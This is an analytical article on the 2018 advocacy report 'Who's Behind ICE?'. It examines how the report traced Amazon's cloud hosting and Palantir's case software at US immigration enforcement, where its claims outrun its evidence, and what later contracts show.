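# "Who's Behind ICE?": the 2018 report on the technology and data contractors of US immigration enforcement

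## Who made the report, and how was it researched?

*Who's Behind ICE? The Tech and Data Companies Fueling Deportations* is a report on the private companies that supply computing, software and personal data to US immigration enforcement. Three advocacy organizations, Mijente, the National Immigration Project of the National Lawyers Guild and the Immigrant Defense Project, published it on 23 October 2018, with research by the firm Empower LLC. Its main claim is that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had come to depend on commercial technology to find and deport people, and that its most important suppliers were Amazon, which rents out servers, and Palantir, which makes the software ICE investigators use to keep and analyze case files.

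ICE belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. Two other DHS agencies deal with immigration. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) polices the border and the ports of entry, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for residence and citizenship. ICE works mainly inside the country, through two divisions. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) handles criminal cases, while Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) arrests, detains and deports people under civil immigration law. Each division has its own case management system. Palantir built the one for HSI, but ERO officers can also query it.

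A cloud host such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage and processing power in its large data centers. If AWS hosts an ICE system, Amazon's machines store the data and run the program, but Amazon may not have written the program, and its staff may not use it to look people up.

The report came out on the same day as MIT Technology Review's *Amazon is the invisible backbone behind ICE's immigration crackdown*, which reported that ICE arrests had risen 42 percent in the first nine months of the Trump administration compared with the same period a year earlier. In June 2018, public anger over the separation of migrant children from their parents was directed at ICE's suppliers, especially Palantir. Employees at Amazon, Google and Microsoft were protesting their companies' government work at the time.

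### The organizations and the two parts of the document

Democracy Now! (2018) described Mijente as a national political hub for Latinx organizing. Mijente was already campaigning against Palantir and had sponsored a protest at the company's offices earlier that year, as Axios' *Amazon, Palantir play "key" role in immigration enforcement* noted. Its two partners are legal organizations. The National Immigration Project supports lawyers who defend immigrants, and the Immigrant Defense Project, in New York, works on the overlap between criminal and immigration law. Empower was the outside research firm.

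The document contains two accounts of who commissioned the research. In their introduction, the three groups write that they commissioned Empower at the start of the Trump administration. According to a note on page 9, the Ford Foundation commissioned Empower to do "strategic corporate research" for the foundation's work on gender, racial and ethnic justice, as a reference for the three groups. Axios and *Tech Companies Are Profiting Off ICE Deportations, Report Shows* (Corbett, 2018) both credited the commission to the groups. The two accounts could both be true if the foundation paid for work the groups had requested, but the document neither confirms this nor gives a sum. In either case, Empower was working for organizations that already opposed ICE, which is a good reason to check its footnotes.

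The groups wrote the first seven pages, which have no footnotes. Their introduction describes the administration's immigration agenda as part of a white supremacist project, backs the abolition of ICE and ends with demands. Empower's text, on pages 10 to 74, has 245 footnotes, many of them to a numbered contract award or a named government document. Empower also says when it is inferring something. It writes that one ICE tool "appears to be" replacing another, and that a San Diego police network has Palantir software "presumably" through the county sheriff. But Empower isn't neutral. It borrows the phrase "racist feedback loop" from a Los Angeles campaign group for a section heading, and its conclusions call for holding contractors accountable.

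The groups' introduction differs from Empower's text in places and states some findings more strongly. Empower wrote that IDENT, the DHS database of fingerprints and faces, backs up its data on Amazon's cloud, but the introduction describes Amazon as "serving as DHS's database" for biometric data on 230 million identities. Empower placed COPLINK, a search tool that more than 5,100 police agencies use, on servers at Nlets, a police data network in Arizona, while the groups placed it on AWS. The groups put data management at about 10 percent of a $44 billion DHS budget, or $4.4 billion, whereas Empower put information technology at $6.8 billion, or 9.4 percent, which implies a total budget of about $72 billion. The press repeated the introduction's versions because they were easier to quote. Democracy Now! used the $44 billion figure, and Axios used the line about the biometric database. Empower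 also made errors, such as giving $141.62 million in cloud spending as 0.2 percent of the $6.8 billion, when the correct figure is about 2.1 percent.

Dates for the report also vary. Empower finished its research on 23 August 2018, two months before publication, but a library record for *Who's Behind ICE?* gives August 2018 as the publication date. The introduction appears again on Mijente's website as *New Report Exposes Tech & Data Companies Behind ICE* (Chavez, 2019), dated 23 October 2019, with the 2018 figures unchanged.

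### The records

Empower listed its sources in section 1.1, and most are public government or corporate records. It relied heavily on privacy impact assessments, in which federal agencies describe what personal data a system holds, where the data come from and who may see them. Empower used the June 2016 assessment of Palantir's case system, Investigative Case Management (ICM), to work out what the system connects to and what ERO uses it for. (Empower calls it "Integrated Case Management" throughout.) It also used such assessments, along with contracts, to make its diagrams of how DHS databases exchange information.

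The company names came from contract awards. The public site USAspending lists each federal award's identification number, recipient and value, with a short description. An agency that buys without full competition normally also has to publish a justification, which can be more revealing because officials must explain why only certain suppliers will do. Empower quoted one in which ICE required a data broker's database to connect to Palantir's analysis software. Procurement papers still reveal new systems. In a 2025 notice, ICE described its plans for ImmigrationOS, software to follow cases from identification to removal, and asked for a prototype before 25 September that year.

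Empower got budget information from the federal IT Dashboard, a public site on government technology spending. DHS had about 380 active technology investments and classed 39 of them as major. The Dashboard has "business case" documents for the major ones, which list their costs, aims and contractors. FedRAMP, the government program that certifies cloud services as secure enough for federal data, publishes a list of which agencies have authorized which services. Empower printed the DHS entries with a warning that they were incomplete. The entries did not show USCIS as an Amazon customer, although according to other sources, all its core systems ran on AWS.

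Empower used lobbying filings to study influence. It identified the companies that had lobbied for a 2014 law on federal technology purchasing, checked how many held FedRAMP authorizations, and added campaign donations from election records. It often relied on LinkedIn profiles and press reports to trace the careers of officials who moved between government and industry.

Some documents came from public records requests, many of them filed by other people. The Palantir contracts with California sheriffs, for instance, were already on MuckRock, a site that files such requests and posts the replies. Empower mostly assembled material that was already public, but it also filed its own requests in Mexico and obtained two agreements between DHS and the Mexican government. The first, from April 2013, came with an action plan under which the two sides would look at ways to lengthen the detention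 of migrants from third countries. The second, from January 2017, governs the exchange of fingerprints and, where available, face images and iris scans of such migrants. Empower translated the quoted passages from Spanish.

The report also drew on conference videos. To show that a DHS information-sharing network had moved to AWS, Empower cited a recording of the network's operations manager describing the move at Amazon's 2018 public sector summit. The source list has no interviews with ICE agents, company staff or people ICE had arrested.

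### How Empower traced ICM to Amazon's cloud

The finding that ICM was moving to Amazon's servers best demonstrates the method. ICE had no direct contract with Amazon for the job, so a search for payments from ICE to Amazon would have found nothing.

Empower first had to connect ICM to a budget line. ICM came out of a program called ICE TECS Modernization, or "TECS Mod", which was meant to replace TECS, a case system from 1987 that ICE shared with CBP. ICE had spent some $60 million on an earlier attempt, under a 2011 contract with the defense company Raytheon, and got nothing it could use. In September 2014 ICE signed a $53.1 million contract with Palantir. The contract's description names ICM as the system to be delivered, so any other contract for "TECS Mod" was likely to concern ICM as well.

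The next step was the program's business case on the IT Dashboard, which lists the contractors and their award numbers. Five of them matter here:

| Contractor | Award total | Work for the program |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir USG | $53.1 million | Build, test and support ICM |
| IntegrityOne Partners | $14.0 million | Move data from the old TECS system into ICM |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | $21.5 million | Technical assistance and a data warehouse |
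| CSRA | $71.8 million | Data center services in Mississippi |
| Four Points Technology | $22.7 million | "AWS GovCloud Hosting" |

Four Points resells other companies' cloud services to the government. GovCloud is a set of Amazon data centers for government customers. The description of the Four Points award names both the Amazon service and the ICE program, connecting ICE to Amazon. Empower cited two ICE procurement justifications dated 15 May 2018, one for the IntegrityOne award and one for Booz Allen's, as further evidence that the contractors' work included the move to GovCloud.

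Last, Empower compared this with a June 2018 letter from Amazon employees to Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive. The letter quoted a forum post in which Palantir's chief information officer said that the company had moved all its own servers to AWS. Empower judged that, for ICM, the government documents supported the employees' claim.

This chain is strong because each link is a numbered public record that a skeptic can retrace. It would have been easy to miss, though, because the notices mean little to anyone who doesn't know what "TECS Mod" is. SAM Daily's *TECS MOD Data Warehousing* (2016), an earlier public notice for the same Booz Allen award, describes only a 13-month extension of data warehousing services and doesn't mention Amazon. A notice in SAM Daily (2017) extends all the program's contracts by six months, to 31 May 2018, for final development and the handover to a new support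 contract.

The evidence suggests that ICE was still moving the system to Amazon's cloud in August 2018. The Mississippi data center still housed some components that month, and Empower mostly wrote that the migration was under way, although one passage described the system as already on Amazon's cloud. Empower also cautioned that the award totals may include work on other projects.

MIT Technology Review reported that Palantir paid Amazon about $600,000 a month and credited the figure to the report's authors. The report contains no such figure, and the award it documents was from ICE to Four Points. The program's cloud budget for fiscal 2019 was $6.3 million, or about $525,000 a month, so the sum is plausible, but it is doubtful that Palantir paid it.

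### What the method can and cannot show

Contracts and privacy assessments can establish that a system exists, who built it and which databases it connects to. They don't show how often agents use it, and they can't link a search to an arrest. MIT Technology Review acknowledged on the day the report was published that little was known about how extensively ICE used ICM. The groups behind the report partly conceded this by calling for more research into how such tools work in practice. Evidence of use has to come from other kinds of documents. WNYC's *Data Company Directly Powers Immigration Raids in Workplace* later described a Palantir representative telling an agent how to classify a piece of data so that ICM could accept the record of a seized cell phone.

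Dollar figures for ICE contracts also have limits. *American Dragnet*, a 2022 study from Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, reviewed 40,715 ICE contracts and used the Mijente report as one of its sources for company names. Its *Appendix A* explains that USAspending records obligations, meaning promises to spend, and that the researchers had no access to what ICE actually paid. Agency staff also enter some values incorrectly. ICE seldom discloses enough to show what it is buying or how agents will use it. For example, one purchase was described only as "required for electronic surveillance operations."

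Resellers are the biggest obstacle to tracing Amazon's role. Empower acknowledged that DHS agencies generally sign with third parties, not all of which name the cloud company they use. It could not identify the host of the platform for sharing biometric data with Mexico, or of HART, the planned successor to IDENT. The contractor for the Mexican platform, Dev Technology, had partnerships with both Amazon and Microsoft, but these do not show which company, if either, hosted it. Empower based its view that Amazon was ahead partly on a keyword search of USAspending, where "Amazon" and "AWS" returned considerably more DHS hosting contracts than rivals' names did. That search can count only contracts whose descriptions name the host. If Microsoft's resellers named the host less often than Amazon's did, the search would exaggerate Amazon's lead, and Empower's text does not rule this out.

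Some of the missing names came out later. American Dragnet found a HART contract for Amazon's services listed under the reseller, again Four Points. ICE has kept buying through Four Points. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported three agreements, worth $341.5 million in total, for the company to supply Amazon and Microsoft hosting. HigherGov, a contract-tracking site, dates one of them to May 2022. In August 2024 ICE placed an order under that agreement that is now worth up to $28.0 million. The government's description of the order, reproduced by HigherGov, names the "Amazon Web Services Environment."

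## What did it find about Amazon, Microsoft and the move to the cloud?

ICM's move to Amazon's servers was part of a larger change at DHS. In 2008, according to Empower's research for the report, DHS agencies kept their systems in 43 data centers, most of them in the Washington area. The department then started moving most of those systems into two new facilities, Data Center 1 at NASA's Stennis Space Center in Mississippi and Data Center 2 in Clarksville, Virginia. CBP also kept its own data center in Springfield, Virginia.

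The firm later known as CSRA ran the new site in Mississippi and HP Enterprise Services ran the one in Clarksville, under contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Accenture won more than $300 million of data center work from CBP in 2017. Empower described a "handover" of federal computing to Amazon, Microsoft and other cloud companies, but DHS had already given most of this work to contractors. The move to the cloud brought in different companies and a new arrangement, in which an agency pays for the capacity it uses.

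### The case for the cloud

In late 2010 Vivek Kundra, the first federal chief information officer, announced the "Cloud First" policy. He estimated that $20 billion of the government's $80 billion annual technology budget could move to cloud services, including over $2.4 billion at DHS, more than at any other agency. The promised saving on data center infrastructure was about 30 percent.

The other argument for the cloud was flexibility. An agency with its own machines has to buy enough for its busiest periods and leave some idle the rest of the time, while a cloud customer can rent more when it needs them. In 2016 Tony Scott, the third federal chief information officer, barred agencies from budgeting for a new or much larger data center without special permission. John Zangardi, the chief information officer of DHS in 2018, wanted several cloud providers because the department's agencies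 had different needs. By May 2018, DHS headquarters had moved 29 applications and chosen another 70 to move.

Kundra had called cloud computing a "compelling business model" for the government. Empower was unimpressed, replying that the cloud companies themselves had presented that model and had seen "colossal benefits", and citing AWS revenues of more than $6 billion a quarter. But Amazon can profit from a policy that also saves public money, and Empower didn't compare what any DHS system cost before and after its move to the cloud. Its suspicion of the policy therefore depends on its evidence about lobbying.

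### Which systems were on Amazon's servers?

Empower wrote that most key immigration enforcement systems were on commercial clouds or moving to them. This claim covers commercial clouds in general, not just Amazon's, and the individual entries vary a good deal.

| System | Agency | Position in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Core systems for handling applications | USCIS | On AWS |
| Biometric Entry-Exit, which checks travelers' identities | CBP | At least partly on AWS |
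| ICM | ICE | Moving to AWS |
| SEVIS, which tracks foreign students and exchange visitors | ICE | Moving to AWS, extent unclear |
| IDENT | DHS | Backups on AWS |
| HART, the planned successor to IDENT | DHS | In development for a cloud, host undisclosed |
| Platform for sharing biometric data with Mexico | DHS and State Department | In development for a cloud, host undisclosed |
| Applications in the Springfield data center | CBP | Due to move to commercial clouds by September 2019 |

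The best-supported entry is for USCIS, which doesn't carry out arrests, although Empower noted that ICE and CBP can see most of the data in its systems. The entry for SEVIS has the weakest support. Empower wrote in one passage that SEVIS and ICM were moving to Amazon "in their entirety", but the footnote mentions only components of SEVIS and cites a contractor's case study. In a later passage, Empower wrote that both systems were already on AWS. The budget suggests the move was small, since cloud services accounted for $360,000 of the $45.7 million for SEVIS in fiscal 2019, less than 1 percent.

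Three systems in the table, ICM, SEVIS and Biometric Entry-Exit, had both a known Amazon connection and a cloud budget for that year. Their cloud budgets total about $11 million, or 8 percent of the $141.62 million that DHS had set aside for cloud services. The true share was probably higher, because Empower found that some systems using the cloud reported no cloud spending. Still, the budget figures aren't enough to show that Amazon was the department's main host, a claim that depends on how often Amazon's name appears in resellers' contracts.

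The groups' introduction claims more than the budget supports. It calls AWS the key contractor in moving DHS's "$6.8 billion information technology (IT) portfolio" to the cloud. That figure was the department's whole technology budget, including border surveillance towers, and very little of it was for cloud services, but the wording makes it sound like the value of the move. The groups also expected the entire portfolio to be on the cloud within a couple of years, whereas Empower had written "most DHS systems". Both changes make Amazon's role look larger, as do the introduction's versions of the IDENT and COPLINK findings.

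### Counting authorizations

The groups also measured Amazon's lead by the number of FedRAMP authorizations it held from federal agencies. Their introduction lists 204 for Amazon and 150 for Microsoft, while Empower's table of companies that lobbied on technology purchasing lists 174 and 132. Salesforce has 31 in the introduction and 30 in the table. The differences might come from a later count, but neither part of the document explains them. They hardly affect the argument, because Amazon has about a third more authorizations than Microsoft in both places.

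The measure is weak because it counts approvals, not use. The list of DHS authorizations that Empower printed includes only one cloud provider specifically for ICE, CGI Federal, even though ICE was then moving its main investigative system to Amazon. More usefully, MIT Technology Review reported that Amazon held 22 percent of all FedRAMP authorizations but 62 percent of those at the highest security level, which law enforcement systems usually need. ICE therefore had an ordinary reason to choose Amazon, because few competitors had the same clearance.

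The magazine's explanation that Palantir chose AWS because its contract required a federally authorized cloud is less convincing. ICE bought the hosting itself, through Four Points, and parts of ICM were still outside the cloud nearly four years after Palantir signed. The magazine's figure of $600,000 a month may come from the Four Points award, since $22.7 million over 38 months is almost exactly that. This is a guess, as the article doesn't explain where the figure came from.

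### Microsoft's part

The findings included much less about Microsoft. Apart from Microsoft's rank in authorizations, Empower documented a contract that let any part of DHS order the company's services, including help with cloud migration, through 2020. It also noted Dev Technology's partnership with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and named Blackstone Technology Group, which had a contract with the DHS procurement office and worked with Microsoft and Oracle on cloud migration. The only Microsoft product on the department's FedRAMP list was Office 365, its email and office software. None of these findings shows that ICE kept case files or fingerprints on Azure.

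Microsoft's account was similar. The company declined to comment when the report came out, but it gave reporters a July 2018 statement, quoted in The Guardian's *Tech firms make millions from Trump's anti-immigrant agenda, report finds* (2018), that described its ICE contract as covering email, messaging and "document management workloads". The records Empower had found don't contradict this, but they are too limited to confirm it. After employees protested that year, Microsoft took down its official statement about ICE and then reposted it, according to the civil liberties site Privacy SOS.

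### Did lobbying win the contracts?

Empower argued that cloud companies had helped shape the rules governing their sales to federal agencies. Its main evidence was the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA), a 2014 law that gave agencies' chief information officers more control over technology budgets and purchases. The law also required agencies to consolidate their data centers, save money and report on progress every quarter. Empower reasoned that because chief information officers often came from technology companies or later joined them, giving them more power also strengthened the industry. It also argued that pressure to close data centers would push agencies toward the cloud.

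The law's House sponsors were Darrell Issa, a California Republican, and Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat. In January 2014, while trying to get the bill through Congress, they announced the Cloud Computing Caucus, made up of members of Congress, together with an advisory group that Amazon, Microsoft and the storage company EMC had founded to lobby. Stephen O'Keeffe ran both the advisory group's parent organization and MeriTalk. In June 2018, he hosted Zangardi and the DHS official in charge of cloud migration at a MeriTalk event. Empower called the arrangement "in essence" a "public-private congressional committee". This overstates it, because a caucus is informal and can't amend or block a bill as a committee can.

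Then there was the money. The political action committees of the three companies, which collect donations and pass them to candidates, had given Issa and Connolly at least $151,000. The total passed $250,000 once Empower added six other members of Congress linked to the advisory group. (MIT Technology Review reported the larger sum as going to the two sponsors alone.)

Empower also traced people's moves between government and technology companies. Kundra went to Salesforce after leaving government, and both of his successors had worked at Microsoft. Bill McElhaney, once a director of systems development at ICE, was working for IntegrityOne when it won its contract on the ICM project. He returned to government in March 2018 as chief information officer of USCIS. His predecessor there, Mark Schwartz, ran technology at the agency from 2010 to 2017, moved its core systems to AWS, and then took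 a job at AWS.

Lobbying for FITARA may have locked the policy in, but it can't have started it. DHS began closing data centers in 2008 and Kundra announced Cloud First in 2010, while the caucus and its advisory group appeared only in 2014. Empower also conceded that the law doesn't cover cloud computing in detail, though it requires agencies to follow federal cloud security guidelines as they consolidate data centers. Empower called the savings requirement a "clear, if veiled" reference to commercial clouds, which is a reasonable interpretation given what Kundra had promised.

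Empower's table of companies that lobbied for FITARA is weaker evidence than it first appears. Empower remarked that most of the 28 companies held FedRAMP authorizations, but 12 had none, and VMware's three authorizations are listed three times, under VMware, Dell and EMC. Only six of the 28 had an authorization from DHS. Of the 22 providers DHS had authorized, 16 did not lobby for FITARA under their own names, although one of them, Softlayer, belonged to IBM, which did. Trade associations also lobbied for the law, and many of the same companies funded them, so it is hard to separate the companies that lobbied from those that didn't.

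The officials' careers don't closely match the contracts either. Two of the three federal chief information officers had come from Microsoft and none from Amazon, so if former employers decided who got the work, Microsoft should have done best. Empower placed Amazon first at DHS. Empower's text doesn't date the donations or compare them with what the same companies gave to other members of Congress. Connolly represented a part of Northern Virginia full of technology contractors, and would have had reason to support the industry without a donation from Amazon.

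Schwartz's case remains the best evidence of influence, but someone who strongly believed in cloud computing might well have chosen AWS and later wanted to work there without any bargain. Evidence that Schwartz and Amazon discussed a job during the migration would make a bargain more likely, but Empower presented none. AWS did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about the relationship. Empower documented that cloud companies had easy access to the people who set policy and bought technology, and that both sides wanted the same thing. It did not show that DHS gave Amazon any particular contract for that reason.

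### What ICE buys from Amazon and Microsoft now

The move that Empower saw under way went ahead. In *All the Ways Big Tech Fuels ICE and CBP*, a WIRED investigation from March 2026, Haskins found an ICE slide presentation from July 2023 showing that ICM ran on AWS. By then about 10,000 people used the system. The slides also show that Amazon hosted "ICE Cloud", the agency's general hosting environment. ICE Cloud contains a data warehouse, the service through which ICE exchanges records with other police agencies, and a hub that passes queries to ICE's arrest and deportation records and to CBP's database of border crossings. So Amazon now hosts considerably more of ICE's systems than Empower could document in 2018. The record of a September 2025 payment also mentions Amazon in connection with a system for the student visa program.

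ICE is still paying for cloud hosting on Amazon. The contract-tracking site Starbridge lists an award for hosting ICE Cloud in the "Amazon Web Services environment", effective from 5 September 2025. Forbes' *ICE And CBP Bought A Record $140 Million In Cloud Services* (2026) reported that ICE bought $25 million of AWS services that month, possibly as part of the same order. ICE also ordered $38 million of Microsoft software through resellers between March and November 2025. Forbes noted that the purchases were for cloud computing and office tools, and not explicitly for surveillance or enforcement.

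Haskins added up contracts dated from January 2023 onward whose records name the companies or their products:

| Supplier | ICE | CBP |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | at least $94 million | at least $81 million |
| Amazon | at least $51 million | at least $158 million |
| Google | at least $921,000 | at least $7 million |

These figures are minimums and have the same blind spot as Empower's keyword search. They still change the order of importance at ICE, because Microsoft has sold more to the agency than Amazon has. The Microsoft figure includes office software as well as hosting, so it doesn't show that Azure holds more ICE data than AWS does.

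Microsoft's role has also grown beyond what the 2018 report described. The payment records Haskins reviewed show ICE using Azure in the office that runs its computer systems and in the office whose lawyers argue deportation cases in court. Azure also supports the "daily operations" of an HSI team that works with electronic surveillance equipment, though the records don't show whether recordings from the equipment are stored there. In February 2026 The Guardian reported, based on leaked documents, that ICE had more than tripled the data it kept on Azure in the six months to January. Microsoft responded that it provided ICE with productivity and collaboration tools and did not think the agency was using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians (Singh, 2026). Cloud services make such rapid growth easy. The increase came as ICE's budget and workforce were expanding quickly, and the volume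 alone doesn't show what kind of data ICE was storing.

The largest new contract is with DHS as a whole. In June 2026 the department gave Amazon the first award under Cumulus, a program for buying cloud services centrally instead of leaving each agency to make its own deals. GovCon Wire's *AWS Lands Potential $2.6B DHS Cumulus Cloud Acquisition Contract* put the potential value at $2.56 billion. Oracle followed in August with up to $568 million (Edwards, *Oracle Books Potential $568M DHS Cumulus Cloud Contract*, 2026), and Google in September with up to $876 million (Edwards, *Google Public Sector Lands $876M DHS Cumulus Cloud Contract*, 2026). DHS also planned an award for Microsoft. These sums are the most DHS may order, not what it has spent, but Amazon's is well above Oracle's and Google's combined. Empower's forecast that Amazon would stay ahead at DHS looks sound so far.

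The official reasons have barely changed since Kundra's time. FedScoop's *AWS secures $2.6B DHS-wide cloud project* reported that DHS wants more flexible purchasing and bigger discounts, and expects to save at least $142 million in the first year. That is about as much as the department's entire reported cloud budget for fiscal 2019. Outsiders can't work out what percentage of current cloud spending this would save, because DHS blacked out that spending in the document justifying the program.

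Cumulus may make Amazon's role easier to trace. The contract notice, which the procurement site FedOps reproduces, requires Amazon to provide the services directly. If ICE orders its hosting through Cumulus, the payments should appear under Amazon's own name.

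## What did it find about Palantir and the data that ICE can search?

Palantir began providing software to ICE's HSI division in 2011, before it won the contract for ICM, the case system that later moved to Amazon's servers. In 2013 it signed a contract to support Gotham, its general program for combining and searching data, and in 2015 ICE renewed the contract for $39.3 million. Empower connected these contracts to FALCON Search and Analysis (FALCON-SA), a separate tool that ICE staff use to find links in data from many sources.

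Palantir got the work on ICM after Raytheon tried and failed to replace TECS. In February 2014, officials from ICE and CBP had to answer to a House subcommittee for the wasted money, and ICE's chief information officer said the agency was already looking at commercial software. That September, Palantir signed up to build a system that was partly ready-made and partly custom. CBP chose Northrop Grumman for its own replacement, under a contract worth up to $407 million. ICE probably chose Palantir because the agency was in a hurry and HSI already used the company's software.

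### What each system does

ICM is an electronic filing system for investigations. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for ICE Investigative Case Management* (2016), an agent opens a case and attaches reports, evidence and "subject records", each of which describes a person, business, vehicle, vessel, aircraft or thing. By default, every ICM user can see these records, and the owner of a record gets an alert when someone else views it. This is meant to show agents when their investigations overlap, for example when a suspect in a Seattle case is phoning a suspect in a Houston case.

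Agents use FALCON-SA for analysis. It receives a copy of ICM's case material every 24 hours and a nightly feed of telephone records, which they can search and chart alongside other data.

ERO keeps its civil arrest and deportation cases in a separate system, the Enforcement Integrated Database (EID), which the contractor Dev Technology manages. Each division can still see much of the other's data. HSI agents can search EID from within ICM and import arrest records, and ERO officers can query ICM.

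The privacy assessment doesn't support Empower's description of ICM as a repository for commercial data as well as government records. DHS wrote that users could not query commercial sources from within ICM and that the system did not take in data directly from them. An agent who found an address in a commercial database had to enter it into ICM by hand. The direct commercial connection that Empower documented was to FALCON.

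### From a police file, a utility bill or a fingerprint

Suppose the police in Tucson arrest a man who is in the country without permission. Their report can go into AZLink, a regional network that runs on the police search tool COPLINK. Officers can search the network by name, employer, associates, "hangout spots" and suspected gang ties, among other things. Arizona is one of the places that exchange records with ICE through its Law Enforcement Information Sharing Service, so an ICE agent may be able to see the report. Empower has better evidence of ICE sharing records with police, since it described the service mainly as a way for police to see filtered ICE records.

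If the man has a warrant or a criminal record, there is a second, much better documented route. The FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC) holds warrants and criminal histories from around the country. An agent working in ICM selects NCIC as a source, and the query goes through ACRIMe, an ERO system that connects ICE to the FBI. The results return to ICM, where the agent can add them to the case. ICE also puts its own records into NCIC, including "immigration lookouts", according to DHS's *Alien Criminal Response Information Management PIA*.

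When the man connects his electricity, his name and new address may end up in CLEAR, a database that the data broker Thomson Reuters sells to police and other investigators. CLEAR also has vehicle, arrest and cell phone records, as well as license plate sightings. HSI's contracts for it were worth up to $46 million. According to an ICE purchasing document quoted by Empower, a "system to system" link between CLEAR and Palantir's FALCON merged the two companies' data to locate people. An HSI agent could therefore find the man's address without contacting the utility.

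How fingerprints reach ICE depends on who takes them. An ICE officer in the field can use a mobile app called EDDIE. DHS's *EID Update (EAGLE, EDDIE, and DAVID)* explains that the app stores what it collects in EID, where a colleague at a desk can see it. An ICM user can then pull the booking record into a case file by entering its event number. If a county jail takes the fingerprints, they go to the FBI, and a program called Secure Communities automatically compares them with the DHS database and alerts ICE to a possible immigration violation. By 2013 the program covered all 3,181 law enforcement jurisdictions in the country, according to Georgetown Law's *ICE built its surveillance dragnet by amassing data*.

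The DHS database in that check is IDENT, which in 2018 held fingerprints, 36.5 million face records and 2.8 million irises. DHS had hired Northrop Grumman to build IDENT's successor, HART, for more than $94 million. HART was meant to match faces and irises better, with voice and DNA as later options, and DHS expected it to be running by late 2019. HART missed that date, and DHS was still relying on IDENT in 2023.

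Empower's findings on social media are less precise. Giant Oak, a Virginia company led by a former CBP chief of staff, had an ICE contract worth up to $37 million for analyzing "open source/social media data". Pen-Link had a contract worth up to about $10 million for software that handles communications records. Because the contract papers name Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter, Empower wrote that ICE used the software to collect and analyze data from those services in ICM's telephone records system. But DHS wrote that this system held no contents of communications, only details such as who contacted whom and when.

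The connections vary in how well Empower could prove them:

| Connection | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| ICM and EID | DHS privacy assessment | Documented |
| ICM and NCIC | DHS privacy assessment | Documented |
| FALCON and CLEAR | ICE purchasing document | Documented |
| ICM and regional police networks | Contract papers that "suggest" a direct link | Inferred |
| San Diego's police network and Palantir software | "Presumably" through the county sheriff | Inferred |
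| ICM and commercial databases | Empower's description | Manual entry only, according to DHS |

Empower expressed doubts in the body of the report that it left out of the executive summary. It wrote in the body that ICM "appears to be" replacing an older tool, ICEPIC, as the system ICE uses to exchange information with police, and that ICEPIC's role "remains unclear". The summary says only that ICM shares information "directly" with police.

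### Was COPLINK made for immigration enforcement?

Empower wrote that COPLINK "was developed specifically for collaboration with federal immigration enforcement," but its own history of the program doesn't support this. The University of Arizona developed COPLINK in 1997 with money from the National Institute of Justice and the National Science Foundation. The partners were the Tucson and Phoenix police, the county sheriff and, in Empower's words, "Tucson CBP". CBP didn't exist in 1997, so that partner must have been one of its predecessors.

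A weaker claim has some support. The university's laboratory listed border security and cross-border crime among its aims, along with detecting false identities and sharing information between police forces in general. The list may partly describe a project called BorderSafe, which the web page Empower cited also covers. Federal border officers helped to shape COPLINK, but local police were at least as important. In its conclusions, Empower also wrongly states that the university developed the software "with DHS funding". DHS was created five years later. It did help to fund AZLink, which may be the source of the confusion.

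COPLINK had changed hands several times by 2018. IBM sold it in 2017 to Forensic Logic, a California company that already ran the police network used by ICE's partners in Texas. Forensic Logic then agreed to integrate CLEAR as well. ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection company now called SoundThinking, bought Forensic Logic in 2022.

### California and Mexico

Palantir had far fewer police customers than COPLINK, but it was widely used in California's fusion centers, where local, state and federal agencies pool intelligence. Agencies there had spent over $50 million on its products since 2009, most of it from DHS grants. In 2014 the Sacramento sheriff asked to buy Palantir software without competitive bidding because the other centers already used it.

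The groups infer too much from this when they argue in their introduction that local police are "in effect" feeding data to ICE whenever they use Palantir systems, because ICE uses the same ones. Two customers of one software company don't automatically share their data. The Los Angeles police and sheriff needed a written agreement to share data between their own Palantir systems.

Empower also reported that police software can repeat the bias in past policing, but the statistical study it cited, on drug policing in Oakland, tested PredPol, which is not a Palantir product.

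The Mexican program gave DHS access to fingerprints from that country's detention centers. It had a budget of about $75 million, and Mexico collected biometrics from more than 30,000 detained migrants in 13 months of 2017 and 2018. The State Department presented the program to Congress as a measure against drug trafficking. William Brownfield, who had run the responsible bureau, told The Washington Post that it was easier to "manage migrant flows" at Mexico's southern border.

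### How "American Dragnet" compares

Georgetown Law's *American Dragnet* (2022) later tried to measure how many people these systems covered. Its researchers spent two years filing hundreds of public records requests and reviewed 13 years of contracts. Empower had worked mostly from public documents and focused on companies and the connections between databases.

The Georgetown researchers found that ICE had used face recognition on the driver's license photos of 32 percent of American adults and had access to the license data of 74 percent. It tracked cars in cities where 70 percent of adults lived. ICE could also automatically learn the new addresses of 74 percent of adults when they connected gas, electricity, phone or internet service in a new home. The utility records came through Thomson Reuters and covered more than 218 million customers. The researchers estimated that ICE spent about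 $2.8 billion on surveillance and data from 2008 to 2021.

These findings support Empower's emphasis on data brokers and suggest that Palantir is only one part of a larger system. However, most of the percentages describe whose records ICE could reach, not whose records it looked up. Georgetown Law's *American Dragnet* (2025) is a reissue with a new foreword and no new findings. It expresses confidence that the shares for driver and utility records had risen a lot, which is plausible, but it doesn't include a new count.

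### Did the technology make sanctuary policies obsolete?

In their introduction, the groups warned that ICE's technology "could make 'Sanctuary' city- and state-level protections obsolete." Empower made a milder claim in its summary, that new tools and data sharing had "lengthened the reach of immigration enforcement." Sanctuary policies, which limit local cooperation with ICE, can restrict both what local officials tell the agency and whether jails help it take custody of people. The evidence for the groups' warning is much stronger for the limits on sharing information than for the limits on helping with custody.

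A city can't easily keep an arrest secret from ICE when the fingerprint check is automatic, and it can't stop a broker from selling an address. Georgetown Law gave two examples from states that had tried to limit ICE's access to data. When officials cut ICE off from a state-run driver database, DHS searches of a separate network of driver data nearly doubled. Oregon passed a law ending state disclosures to ICE, and soon afterward its motor vehicle department agreed to sell license records to Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the two main brokers supplying ICE with driver information.

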